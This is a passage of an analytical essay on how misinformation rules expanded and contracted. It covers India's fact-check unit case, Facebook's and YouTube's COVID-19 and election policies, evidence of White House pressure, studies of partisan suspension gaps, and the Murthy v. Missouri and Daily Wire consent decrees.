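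Suppose a reporter writes on X that a ministry has finished only 40,000 of the 100,000 homes it promised. The ministry puts the figure at 90,000 because it also counts homes without roofs, so the unit calls the post misleading. X could keep the post up and defend it in court, but deleting it would be cheaper and safer. Darius Khambata, a lawyer for the challengers, told the Supreme Court that this was why no platform had contested the rule. The challengers were Kunal Kamra, a comedian known for political satire, and associations of editors and magazines.

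The government promised the Bombay High Court that it would not appoint the unit while the case was going on, and extended that promise 11 times. In January 2024 two judges disagreed on every aspect of the case, so it went to a third, Justice A. S. Chandurkar. On 11 March he declined to suspend the rule in the meantime. Nine days later the government appointed the fact-check unit of its own Press Information Bureau, and the Supreme Court stayed the appointment the next day.

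Justice Neela Gokhale, who would have upheld the rule, read several safeguards into it, such as letting platforms add a disclaimer instead of deleting a post, and applying the rule only to people who knew that a claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Khambata objected that none of these safeguards appeared in the text and that Gokhale had in effect rewritten it. The government also promised that the unit would leave satire and political opinion alone. Another lawyer, Gautam Bhatia, replied that promising to apply an unconstitutional rule fairly does not make the rule constitutional. British ministers' assurances about their own unit have a similar weakness.

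In September 2024 Chandurkar sided with Justice Gautam Patel, which made a majority against the rule. His opinion, Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra versus Union of India* (2024), gives several grounds:

- India's constitution lists eight grounds for restricting speech, such as public order and defamation, and falsehood is not one of them. Citizens have no separate "right to the truth" that the state must enforce.
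- The government would be judging its own cause. A later appeal to a court was not enough of a safeguard.
- The rule did not define "fake or false or misleading" or explain how the unit should identify such material.
- The older part of the rule covered people who shared falsehoods "knowingly and intentionally", but those words did not apply to the new part. An honest mistake about the government could therefore count.
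- A newspaper could print a statement that the rule would restrict online.
- The ministry had gone beyond its powers under the parent act, and had not shown that it put the amendment before Parliament as the act requires.

The third and fourth grounds are the most relevant to drift. Like a mandate that includes malinformation, a rule this loose could have covered much political argument without being widened.

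The government appealed, and on 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the Bombay ruling, as Bawa (2026) reports in *'Important Issue'*. The Chief Justice, Surya Kant, called some platforms' behaviour dangerous and said that clear guidelines were needed. According to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*, the court intends to set out principles for curbing misinformation online, so its judgment could go well beyond this one unit. The case was still pending when Supreme Court Observer last updated its tracker, *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*, that month.

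### Which limits held

France's four conditions seem to have held best. After five years the decree still excludes arguments among French people, and when officials wanted more data they had to seek outside opinions and publish a new decree. But much of the evidence for this comes from the official in charge. Britain's record looks worse partly because outsiders obtained the unit's files and emails. Outsiders doing a similar check in France could start with the 85 campaigns that VIGINUM did not link to a foreign actor, and examine whether analysts stopped work once they found no such link.

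In Britain, approval by ministers did little to keep the unit from monitoring political criticism, since some of the posts it collected were about those same ministers' policies. Chandurkar's objection to a government judging its own case also applies here, though less strongly, because a platform that ignores the unit's flags loses no legal protection. Publicity may have restrained the unit more than its rules did, if Big Brother Watch's figure is right.

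The Indian courts stopped the fact-check unit completely, but the government has other ways to get posts removed. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reports that officials are using section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act to make Meta and X take posts down, with little transparency or legal recourse for users. Under that section, officials have to call a post unlawful, but not false. Kamra has also challenged Sahyog, the government portal for sending these notices. The Bombay High Court adjourned that case indefinitely on 11 September 2026, according to Benwal (2026) in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*.

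## How platforms' misinformation rules grew and shrank

Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made on 8 February 2021 and allowed it again on 26 May. Facebook writes its own rules, so no legislature or court took part in either decision. Outsiders can still check whether each new rule fitted the company's stated reason for removing posts, and look for evidence of why the company changed the rule.

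### From spammers' hoaxes to vaccine claims

Facebook's fact-checking programme began in December 2016 with a narrow target. Mosseri (2016) wrote in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* that the company was concentrating on "the worst of the worst", meaning clear hoaxes that spammers spread for their own gain. Facebook would use reports from users and other signals to choose stories to send to outside fact-checkers. If the fact-checkers judged a story fake, Facebook would mark it as disputed, link to an explanation and might rank it lower. People could still share the story after seeing a warning, but could not promote it as an advertisement.

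The programme came to cover much more than hoaxes. By 2022 fact-checkers could also rate a post "partly false" or "missing context", according to Meta's (2022) request to its Oversight Board. A post can lack context without containing anything false, which brings it close to malinformation. Meta usually labelled such posts without demoting them, but it also demoted those about COVID-19. Software extended each verdict to copies of the same story. Rosen (2020) reported in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* that about 4,000 fact-checks led to warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, or roughly 10,000 posts per fact-check.

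Facebook reserved removal for more dangerous falsehoods. Before the pandemic, it removed a false post only when local experts warned that the particular post could contribute to imminent physical harm. On 28 January 2020 it began removing whole categories of false health claims worldwide during public health emergencies, if health authorities said the claims were false and could directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. It described later additions in company announcements, including Clegg (2020), *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps*, and Facebook (2020).

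| Date | False claims that Facebook began removing | How the claim could injure someone |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019, Pakistan | Rumours about the polio vaccine | Attackers had already killed health workers |
| December 2019, Samoa | Nine vaccine hoaxes | Parents refuse the vaccine during a deadly measles outbreak |
| January 2020 | False cures and false information about treatment | Someone drinks bleach or avoids a hospital |
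| March 2020 | Physical distancing does not help | Someone catches or spreads the virus |
| December 2020 | COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips, and other debunked claims about them | Someone refuses the vaccine and later falls ill |
| February 2021 | Vaccines in general are toxic or cause autism | The same, for other diseases as well |
| February 2021 | COVID-19 is man-made | The announcement gave no explanation |

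The causal chain from post to injury gets longer over time. A false claim about a vaccine does physical harm only if a reader believes it, refuses the vaccine, and then catches the disease or passes it on. Many people could have died that way during the pandemic, but the harm was hardly "imminent" in the ordinary sense. The Japan Times (2020) reported that in August 2020 Facebook's own vaccine policy lead said most false claims about the vaccines then in development did not meet the threshold of imminent harm.

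The December change was reasonable, since people could not refuse a COVID-19 vaccine before one existed. Facebook presented the new removals as an application of its existing rule and did not announce a lower threshold. But the test did become easier to pass, because almost any false criticism of a vaccine could lead people to refuse it. *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, an Oversight Board opinion from April 2023, describes an exchange in which Meta asked a health authority whether the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks was false and whether it could lead people to refuse vaccination. The authority replied that there was no evidence for the claim, though it noted some cases of heart inflammation, and that unfounded fear of heart attacks could lead to refusal.

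The February 2021 expansion also raised the penalties, so that accounts and groups that kept sharing the banned claims could now be removed from the platform. Rosen's announcement limited the ban on claims about vaccines in general to the duration of the pandemic. By 2022, however, Meta's rules had a section on vaccine misinformation separate from the one on public health emergencies, which suggests that the emergency measure had become a standing rule.

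### The claim that the virus was man-made

In March 2020 Facebook declined to remove conspiracy theories about the origin of the virus. Clegg classed them as claims that do not directly result in physical harm and left them to fact-checkers. Eleven months later the company banned the claim that the virus was "man-made or manufactured". It said it had consulted the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, but did not explain how believing the claim would injure anyone.

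Facebook could have argued that this ban helped prevent harm. Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, later told the Oversight Board that people had made Asian Americans scapegoats for the virus, and some of that hostility was violent. Someone who thought the virus was a weapon might also distrust the vaccine. But the company published no such reasoning, so this is probably the clearest case in its pandemic rules of the list of banned subjects growing past the harm threshold that was supposed to limit it.

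Facebook's published ban covered claims that the virus was man-made, which is narrower than many people remember. A natural virus can also escape from a laboratory, since researchers collect and store them. Facebook's own staff blurred this distinction in an internal email from June 2021, quoted in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024). They wrote that the company had started removing the "Wuhan lab leak theory" in February. If moderators read the rule the same way, they took down posts that its wording allowed. A sample of the posts Facebook removed that spring would show whether they did.

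On 26 May 2021, Facebook lifted its ban on claims that the virus was man-made, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts. The same day, President Biden announced that he had asked US intelligence agencies to look further into the question. To lift the ban, Facebook only had to accept that the question was open, not that the virus was man-made, and the question had been just as open in February.

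### The Oversight Board and the list of 80 claims

In an earlier case, the Oversight Board had overturned Facebook's removal of a French post alleging a scandal at the country's medicines regulator. The Board found the company's rule on misinformation and imminent harm "inappropriately vague" and asked for a clearer one. Meta eventually produced a separate standard on misinformation and a public list of banned claims. These changes made the rule easier for users to understand and also let staff widen it one claim at a time without changing the general standard.

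By 2022 the list had about 80 entries. Some were specific, such as the claim that distancing orders were a cover for installing 5G equipment, and others were broad, such as the claim that distancing does not help. Jokes, political opinions, personal stories and questions were exempt, so a user could ask whether vaccines cause autism but could not assert that they do. Meta removed 27 million posts and other items under the policy between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million of them, about 5%, on appeal. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because many users never appeal and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had capacity.

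Meta had asked the Board whether it should keep removing these claims or switch to milder measures. The Board answered that removal was justified while the WHO's global emergency lasted, but that Meta should start reassessing every claim on the list. Its members disagreed, and the Board described its opinion as a compromise.

According to the opinion, Meta needed a health authority to confirm that a claim was false and dangerous before adding it to the list, but had no regular process for removing claims. Meta told the Board that it had no information suggesting that any of the 80 claims had become true or harmless, but it had not checked with the health authorities again. It had changed its position on at least two claims, about the virus's origin and its mortality rate. The public list had no change log, so outsiders could not easily tell when a claim had been added or removed. The Board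 recommended a change log and regular reports on government requests.

Meta also could not show how well the policy worked. Some experts told the Board that removals had greatly reduced misinformation, but Meta had no figures from before the policy to compare with later ones. It estimated that over three weeks in March 2022, posts about COVID-19 made up 1–2% of views of Facebook posts in the United States, and that about 0.1% of those views were of posts that broke the rules. That is one or two of every 100,000 views of Facebook posts there. This low share might mean that the policy had succeeded, or that such posts had never been common.

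Meta did scale back one part of its response because of evidence. The company had been attaching neutral labels, with a link to official information, to posts about COVID-19, whether true or false. In an experiment, it showed some users each label only once every 30 days and showed others no labels. Misinformation did not increase significantly in any group, and people who rarely saw the labels were the most likely to click on them. Meta limited the labels and then dropped them.

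The removal rule ended mainly because its first condition, an emergency, no longer held. The WHO declared the global emergency over in May 2023, and in June Meta promised a "more tailored approach" in an update to *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies* (Clegg, 2022). The rule stopped applying in the United States and other countries that no longer treated the pandemic as an emergency, according to Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*. Like the expiry date in the Global Engagement Center's statute, the emergency condition meant somebody had to justify keeping the rule.

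### YouTube and Twitter

YouTube also widened its rules. In December 2020, once enough states had certified their results, it banned new videos claiming that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome of the presidential election. In September 2021, it extended its ban on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines to cover other approved vaccines.

YouTube dropped the election rule in June 2023, saying that removals might restrict political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. It had changed its view of what removal achieved, though the facts about the 2020 election were the same. That is a better reason to narrow a rule than a new guess about what is true. In September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that creators could apply to return if YouTube had closed their channels for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 or election rules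 that no longer existed. Few platforms that dropped a rule have also tried to undo its effects.

Twitter made its most famous decision of the period under a rule against distributing hacked material, not a misinformation rule. In October 2020 it stopped users from sharing a New York Post story based on files from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate. Within two days Twitter rewrote the rule so that it would remove hacked material only when the hackers or people working with them had posted it. News organisations later authenticated some of the emails in the files. Twitter's rule did not depend on the story being false, though critics often cite the episode as proof that platforms cannot judge what is false. The problem was that a rule aimed at hackers could also block a newspaper's reporting, which Twitter's rewrite addressed directly.

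Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation rule in November 2022, less than a month after Elon Musk bought the company. The change of owner is an obvious explanation.

### What the emails and dates show

The House committee's Republican staff argue in their report that pressure from the Biden White House caused Facebook, YouTube and Amazon to tighten their rules in 2021. They obtained tens of thousands of internal documents, and the ones they quote are good evidence for part of this argument.

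Amazon is the most convincing case of government pressure changing a platform's policy. On 2 March 2021 a White House official asked to discuss "propaganda and misinformation" on the site. Two days later, an employee wrote in an internal message that "criticism from the Biden Administration" had prompted a change in the bookstore's policy. The employee had no obvious reason to invent this motive. On 9 March Amazon began marking anti-vaccine books "Do Not Promote". But the committee says that Amazon "accelerated" its consideration of the policy, so the pressure may have affected when Amazon acted more than whether it would have acted.

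Facebook's emails are a little less clear about the cause. In July 2021 Nick Clegg, who ran its public policy, asked why the company had removed claims that Covid-19 was man-made. An employee replied that it had been under pressure from the administration "and others" to do more, and added, "We shouldn't have done it." Two causes also appear in the June email, "public pressure" and tense conversations with the administration. By August Facebook's leadership wanted more aggressive options against misinformation, and a member of staff gave one reason, continued criticism from the administration.

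The evidence about YouTube is weaker. YouTube sent the White House its proposed vaccine policy on 21 September 2021 and asked for feedback. The committee quotes a reply calling the policy "a great step", but it came eight days later, after YouTube had announced the policy. So YouTube wanted the White House's approval, but the exchange doesn't show that officials changed the text.

Dates are most useful for ruling out causes. Facebook's ban on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and YouTube's election rule both came in December 2020, before Biden took office, so pressure from his administration cannot explain them. Facebook had also acted against the sitting administration's interests in August 2020, when it removed a video in which President Trump said that children were "almost immune" to COVID-19.

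Dates are much less useful for choosing between causes that arrived together. Within a few weeks in early 2021, Facebook faced a new administration, the start of mass vaccination and the Oversight Board's criticism of its rules. The committee points out that three companies tightened their rules after hearing from the White House, but all three were also operating in the same pandemic. For similar reasons, the Supreme Court later had trouble tracing particular moderation decisions to particular officials.

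The committee says that Facebook "preemptively" banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, and later realised that the White House cared more about vaccines. Facebook seems to have banned the claim without a specific request, in the hope of pleasing officials who wanted it to do more. This should trouble anyone worried about jawboning (informal government pressure on platforms), because a public log of government requests would not have shown this influence.

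Facebook executives sometimes refused. Clegg told a White House adviser that removing a post comparing the vaccines to asbestos would intrude on traditional boundaries of free expression. Business Insider, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that another Facebook vice-president saw "a significant gap" between what the White House wanted removed and what the company was comfortable removing. But Clegg wrote in July 2021 that Facebook had "bigger fish to fry" with the administration and should look for ways to respond to its concerns. A company that has more important business with the administration can refuse a particular request and still change its rules later.

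DW's *Zuckerberg* (2024) reports that in August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the committee's chairman that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook to take down certain posts, including humour and satire. He also wrote, in a passage that the Free Speech Union quotes, that "it was our decision" and that the company had changed its enforcement "in the wake of this pressure". Both sides have cited this letter in their support. Its wording places the changes after the pressure but doesn't establish that the pressure caused them. Zuckerberg was also writing to a committee that had threatened to hold him in contempt of Congress. His private message of June 2021 is better evidence. He told colleagues that Facebook often regretted compromising its standards because of pressure from an administration, which comes close to admitting that it had done so.

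Other causes are harder to assess. Press coverage clearly mattered in 2016, when Facebook set up fact-checking after a backlash over false election stories. In the emails quoted in the committee's summary, employees mostly express doubts rather than demand stricter rules, and nobody mentions advertisers. But the committee was investigating the government, so it had little reason to publish emails about pressure from advertisers or employees.

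Scientific uncertainty explains some of the changes too. Facebook had good reason to rely on health authorities in early 2020, when little was known about the virus, and to revise its list as they learned more. But uncertainty doesn't explain why Facebook banned a claim about the virus's origin before anyone knew what the origin was.

### The end of US fact-checking

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would replace its US fact-checkers with Community Notes. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) reports that Meta also loosened its restrictions on criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people, and limited its automated searches to the most serious violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism. It would deal with lesser violations only after a user reported them. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026),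 in *Bending the Rules*, call this a "paradigm shift" for a company that had spent years building centralised enforcement.

Platformer presents the announcement as an attempt to win over Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if he did anything illegal during the 2024 election. Asked about the changes, Trump said they were "probably" a result of his threats. The timing fits, and Meta had an obvious motive because it was defending a federal antitrust case. But Platformer quotes no internal message that gives Trump's threats as the reason. For now, the evidence that pressure loosened Meta's rules in 2025 is weaker than the evidence that pressure tightened them in 2021, though anyone who accepts either conclusion on timing alone should accept both.

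Zuckerberg gave a different reason, that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Alexios Mantzarlis, who helped Meta set up the programme, replied that conservatives share more misinformation, so even a neutral system would act against them more often. He has an interest in defending his work, but researchers have tested the claim.

### Whether unequal enforcement shows bias

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They drew a random sample of 9,000 from 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had used a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

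The researchers then looked at what these people had shared in the month before the election. They collected ratings of 60 news sites from eight professional fact-checkers and, because critics might call the fact-checkers biased, from ordinary people as well. The second panel had 970 people, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* By this panel's ratings, the median Trump supporter had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. Trump supporters had also shared far more such links by the Republicans' ratings alone.

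A neutral rule could produce a gap like this. Suppose a platform has 10,000 users in Group A, 4% of whom break the misinformation rule, and 10,000 in Group B, 1% of whom do. The platform catches 80% of rule-breakers in each group and never suspends an innocent user. It will suspend 320 people in Group A and 80 in Group B, a ratio of 4 to 1, without using any information about which group a user belongs to.

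The same ratio can also come from bias, as two variations on the example show.

| Situation | Group A | Group B | Suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, same error rate | 400 break the rule; the platform catches 80% | 100 break the rule; the platform catches 80% | 320 to 80 |
| Uneven enforcement | 200 break the rule; the platform catches 80% | 200 break the rule; the platform catches 20% | 160 to 40 |
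| Uneven choice of subjects | 400 share falsehoods, all about elections; the platform catches 80% | 400 share falsehoods, 100 of them about elections; the platform catches 80% of those | 320 to 80 |

In the last row, the platform polices only falsehoods about elections and applies its rule perfectly fairly. Any unfairness comes from its decision to police that subject and ignore what the other 300 people in Group B were saying.

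Suspending innocent users at the same rate in both groups makes a real difference in behaviour look smaller. If the platform in the first row also suspended 1% of innocent users in each group, the totals would be 416 and 179, and the ratio would fall to 2.3 to 1.

Mosleh and colleagues conclude that unequal suspension rates alone are not evidence of bias, which seems right, but they don't claim to have ruled bias out. Nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended each account. The nine months studied included January 2021, when Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol. Some of those suspensions may have had little to do with sharing unreliable news. A link to an unreliable site can also lead to an accurate article. The study's fourfold difference is in links per person, not in the share of people who broke a rule, so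 its closeness to the 4.4 ratio is partly a coincidence.

The study also can't settle whether Twitter was fair in choosing which subjects its rules covered. In late 2020 and early 2021, the major platforms had special rules about election fraud and COVID-19, two subjects on which Trump's supporters were especially likely to share false claims. Those may well have been the most dangerous falsehoods then. A critic could reply that the platforms would have written different rules if their staff had had other worries. As Reason points out, Democrats were surely more likely to share dubious explanations for the result after they lost the 2016 election, and the platforms had no comparable election rule at that time.

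Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) later addressed part of this objection in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. They studied Community Notes on X, where volunteers rather than the platform choose which posts to write notes on. Their data covered 218,382 notes proposed on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans had written 60% of the posts with a proposed note and 70% of those whose note passed, 2.3 times as many of the latter as Democrats, although Democrats appeared to post more on X overall.

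The rise from 60% to 70% is the most telling result. It suggests that the gap did not come mainly from Democratic volunteers attacking Republicans, because requiring agreement across viewpoints should have reduced such a gap. Volunteers did propose many partisan notes, but of the 1,011 they wrote on Joe Biden's posts, for example, only 13 passed. Republicans also wrote most of the posts with helpful notes in every subject the researchers reported, from 64% on the economy to 82% on health. A platform's choice of subjects is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, at least in that period.

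Subtracting the 2.3 figure from Twitter's 4.4 wouldn't give the amount of bias, because the two studies cover different years, users and kinds of action. Volunteers also decide which posts deserve a note, and they may miss falsehoods that circulate among like-minded people. Still, Renault and colleagues reasonably argue that their results weaken the case for dropping fact-checkers as biased.

Neither study examined the decisions of Meta's fact-checkers, who could have rated every post accurately and still been biased in choosing which ones to rate. Meta told the Oversight Board that they never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queue. Meta could have used that queue to compare how often fact-checkers picked equally false and equally popular posts from each side, but it published no such comparison when it ended the programme.

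## What courts and settlements decided about government pressure

American officials may try to persuade a company to stop carrying someone's speech, but they may not coerce the company. Officials' emails to platforms in 2021 probably changed some moderation rules, but that doesn't make the emails illegal.

### The line between persuasion and coercion

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. In 2017 the department found that a policy promoted by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, illegally insured gun owners for intentional crimes. According to the NRA, Vullo then told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in the company's unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. Seven weeks later she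 wrote to the firms she regulated, encouraging them to review their dealings with the NRA.

All nine justices agreed that Vullo's pressure on the NRA's business partners would violate the First Amendment if the NRA's account was true. The test is whether somebody could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's power over the company, what the official said and how the company reacted. Vullo could open investigations and bring charges, and Lloyd's agreed to scale back its NRA business. It made no difference that some of the insurance was illegal, or that Vullo pressured the partners instead of the NRA itself.

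A county health officer who emails the owner of a local web forum to say that a post about contaminated tap water is wrong, and attaches the test results, is using persuasion. If the county's licensing officer sends the same email and adds that the permit for the owner's café is up for review next week, it is probably coercion, even though neither officer orders the owner to delete the post.

The test does not depend on whether the official was acting within a mandate. An agency could go far beyond its mandate by sending polite emails about new subjects without violating the First Amendment.

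An appeals court still dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

### Missouri v. Biden in the lower courts

In May 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies for pressing platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. Five social media users joined them that August. On 4 July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, of the federal district court in western Louisiana, issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. It barred the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI, CISA and others from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech. That wording covered persuasion as well as coercion, so the health officer's email might have violated the order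 if the officer had worked for a federal agency and had asked for the post to be removed.

The Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, narrowed the order. It removed the State Department and an infectious disease institute from the order, and barred the remaining officials only from coercing or "significantly" encouraging platforms. It interpreted significant encouragement as active control over a platform's decision. The court found that the FBI and the White House, which acted with the Surgeon General's office, had probably done both. It found that the CDC and CISA had significantly encouraged platforms but had not coerced them.

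### Why the Supreme Court reversed

In June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out the injunction in *Murthy v. Missouri* by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a right to bring the claim, so it did not decide whether anyone had coerced a platform. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of their posts in response to something a defendant did.

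Barrett looked first at past restrictions. Plaintiffs had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted their speech on it, and most could not. The three doctors among the plaintiffs complained about Twitter and LinkedIn but relied on White House messages to Facebook. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed the FBI for Twitter's rule on hacked material, but his own declaration showed that Twitter had acted under its rule against posting intimate images without consent. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had begun restricting her posts before almost all of its exchanges with the White House and the CDC.

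Hines also failed to show a future risk. By the time she joined the case in August 2022, the officials' messages about COVID-19 had "slowed to a trickle". An order against officials would not have made Facebook drop its rules either, even if pressure had helped to create them.

Barrett also criticised Doughty's factual findings, many of which she said "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous". A White House official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had pointed the official to a portal for reporting similar accounts. Doughty had described this as a streamlined process for White House "censorship requests". He had also counted statements by members of Congress, who were not defendants, and had wrongly said that Facebook agreed to censor posts that broke none of its rules. Some of the people who made moderation decisions also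 disputed his account. In the Knight Institute's *Getting the Facts Straight* (2023), one describes the surreal experience of "learning that my decisions are not my own".

These errors weaken the claim of one coordinated censorship campaign, but they don't show that the officials did nothing wrong. Barrett accepted that the government had "played a role in at least some" moderation choices. She also wrote that the link between officials and past restrictions would have been "the whole ball game" if the plaintiffs had sought compensation.

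### The dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought that Hines had standing and that the officials' conduct was "blatantly unconstitutional". He focused on Hines, Facebook, and officials in the White House and the Surgeon General's office.

In March 2021 a White House adviser told Facebook that officials were "considering our options on what to do about it". The next month the White House's director of digital strategy complained that Facebook had demoted a video by the television host Tucker Carlson instead of removing it, and twice brought up the attack on the Capitol. In July President Biden said that platforms were "killing people". Days later his communications director said the White House was reviewing Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what users post. Facebook asked how to "get back to a good place" with the White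 House and soon told the Surgeon General's office that it would expand its COVID-19 policies.

This account fits the Vullo test quite well, because the officials were powerful, their threats were thinly veiled and the company largely gave way. Alito added that platforms are easier to pressure than newspapers because they depend on Section 230, fear antitrust cases and want American diplomats' help with foreign regulators. He warned that a coercive campaign "carried out with enough sophistication" might now escape the courts.

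The two opinions disagree about why Facebook widened its list of banned claims in February 2021. Barrett treated this as Facebook's own decision because the company announced it before White House officials began communicating with it. Alito blamed the White House, quoting the part of Facebook's internal email that mentions the administration but not the part that mentions public pressure. He took the quotation from the House committee's May 2024 report, which came out after both lower courts had ruled. Testimony from the employees who wrote such emails might have settled the question, but the case ended before trial.

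### The two consent decrees of 2026

After the Supreme Court's ruling, Doughty let the plaintiffs seek more evidence to prove their standing. Then Donald Trump returned to office, and the government lost interest in defending the case. Two of the doctors withdrew as plaintiffs because they had joined the government. One of them, Jay Bhattacharya, now ran the National Institutes of Health, a defendant in the case. The remaining plaintiffs settled with the government, and Doughty approved the agreement on 25 March 2026, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

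On 8 April another federal judge, Jeremy Kernodle, signed a decree in the lawsuit that The Daily Wire, The Federalist and Texas had filed over the Global Engagement Center. The table compares the *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana with the *Consent Decree* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas.

| | Missouri v. Biden | Daily Wire v. State Department |
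|---|---|---|
| Binds | The Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA | The State Department and its contractors and agents |
| Protects | The plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube | Constitutionally protected speech by Americans and domestic media outlets |
| Bars | Threatening to punish platforms unless they remove or reduce posts; directing or vetoing their decisions | Using, recommending or funding tools intended to suppress, demonetise, downgrade or fact-check that speech |
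| Still allows | Giving platforms information to use as they wish; calling posts wrong, without a threat | Work on foreign threats, alone or with other governments; officials' own criticism of speech |
| Reporting | Notice to staff within 30 days | Notice to staff and grantees, training in 2030 and 2035, and a compliance letter every year |
| Ends | Ten years after approval | 31 January 2036 |

The first decree is weak. Suppose that in 2030 the CDC threatens X with an investigation unless it removes a post by Hines. She would have to give the agency at least fifteen business days to correct the violation before going to court, and the judge could then only order the agency to withdraw the statement and declare it void. If the post were by a nurse in Ohio instead, she would have no rights under the decree. She could bring her own lawsuit, but she would have to pass the same standing test that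 Hines failed.

The choice of agencies is also odd. The decree's injunction omits the White House and the FBI, which the Fifth Circuit had found probably coerced platforms, but covers the CDC and CISA, which the same court had found did not coerce anyone. The decree also states generally that "the Government" may not threaten platforms in this way, but the court can enforce only the part about the three agencies.

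Paragraph 24 of the decree allows the three agencies to give platforms information and to call posts false, as long as they make no threat. CISA could therefore go back to forwarding election officials' complaints with its old disclaimer. The decree also doesn't limit the subjects CISA may cover, so it would not have prevented the agency's move from election claims to vaccines.

The Daily Wire decree comes closer to dealing with drift, because it separates foreign propaganda from American speech. State Department staff could still trace how a Russian story reached a website in Ohio if the website's article had a "direct nexus" to a foreign operation that threatened national security. But they could not pay a company to build a tool for downgrading the website. The department's grants for tools against foreign threats must require recipients to make reasonable efforts to avoid affecting Americans,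 for example by limiting where the tools work.

The decree's definition of fact-checking includes tools that discredit a statement for an "alleged lack of context", so it covers much of what officials used to call malinformation. The definition excludes Community Notes, tools that only confirm where a picture came from, and the government's own statements.

Most of these limits depend on intent, so a tool that affects American outlets by accident would not usually breach them. The Daily Wire and The Federalist get extra protection, because the department may not promote a tool on its website if the tool has the effect of suppressing or fact-checking their speech, even unintentionally. The annual compliance letters also go to these two outlets, and nobody outside the case can enforce the decree. A limit on government favouritism would be more convincing if it protected all news outlets equally.

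### What the decrees prove

Several of the plaintiffs have presented the settlements as proof that the government censored speech. The Missouri Attorney General's Office says the first decree "acknowledges" that the Biden administration censored posts. Eric Schmitt, who brought the case as Missouri's attorney general and is now a senator, announced in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". Neither claim is accurate. The decree describes censorship as the plaintiffs' allegation, and paragraph 17 says the agreement is not an admission or evidence of any allegation. The decree also quotes President Trump's accusation that the previous administration censored Americans, which is not a court finding.

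The plaintiffs' claims about the future are better supported. The Federalist (2026) says that the second decree will stop a later administration from quietly creating a new centre to prompt companies to censor Americans, or from funding tools aimed at domestic outlets. That is roughly right for the State Department until 2036, but other departments could still do both. The Daily Wire's *State Dept Reaches Censorship Settlement With Daily Wire* calls the two outlets "compliance monitors", a fairly accurate description of the arrangement.

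DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, argues that neither case established that a "censorship regime" existed. Defendants normally settle to avoid the cost or risk of losing, but she says the government wanted to lose these cases. The Justice Department's announcement of the Daily Wire settlement supports her. The department said the settlement was "righting the historic wrong" of the Biden years, although its lawyers had earlier told the court that the Global Engagement Center never funded or promoted technology aimed at Americans.

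DiResta slightly overstates the Supreme Court's holding when she writes that the plaintiffs could not show the agencies had ever sought to do what the first decree forbids. The Court ruled on whether the plaintiffs could link the restrictions placed on them to officials, and left open whether officials had made threats. Her main point still stands, because no court reached a final judgment on the facts in either case.

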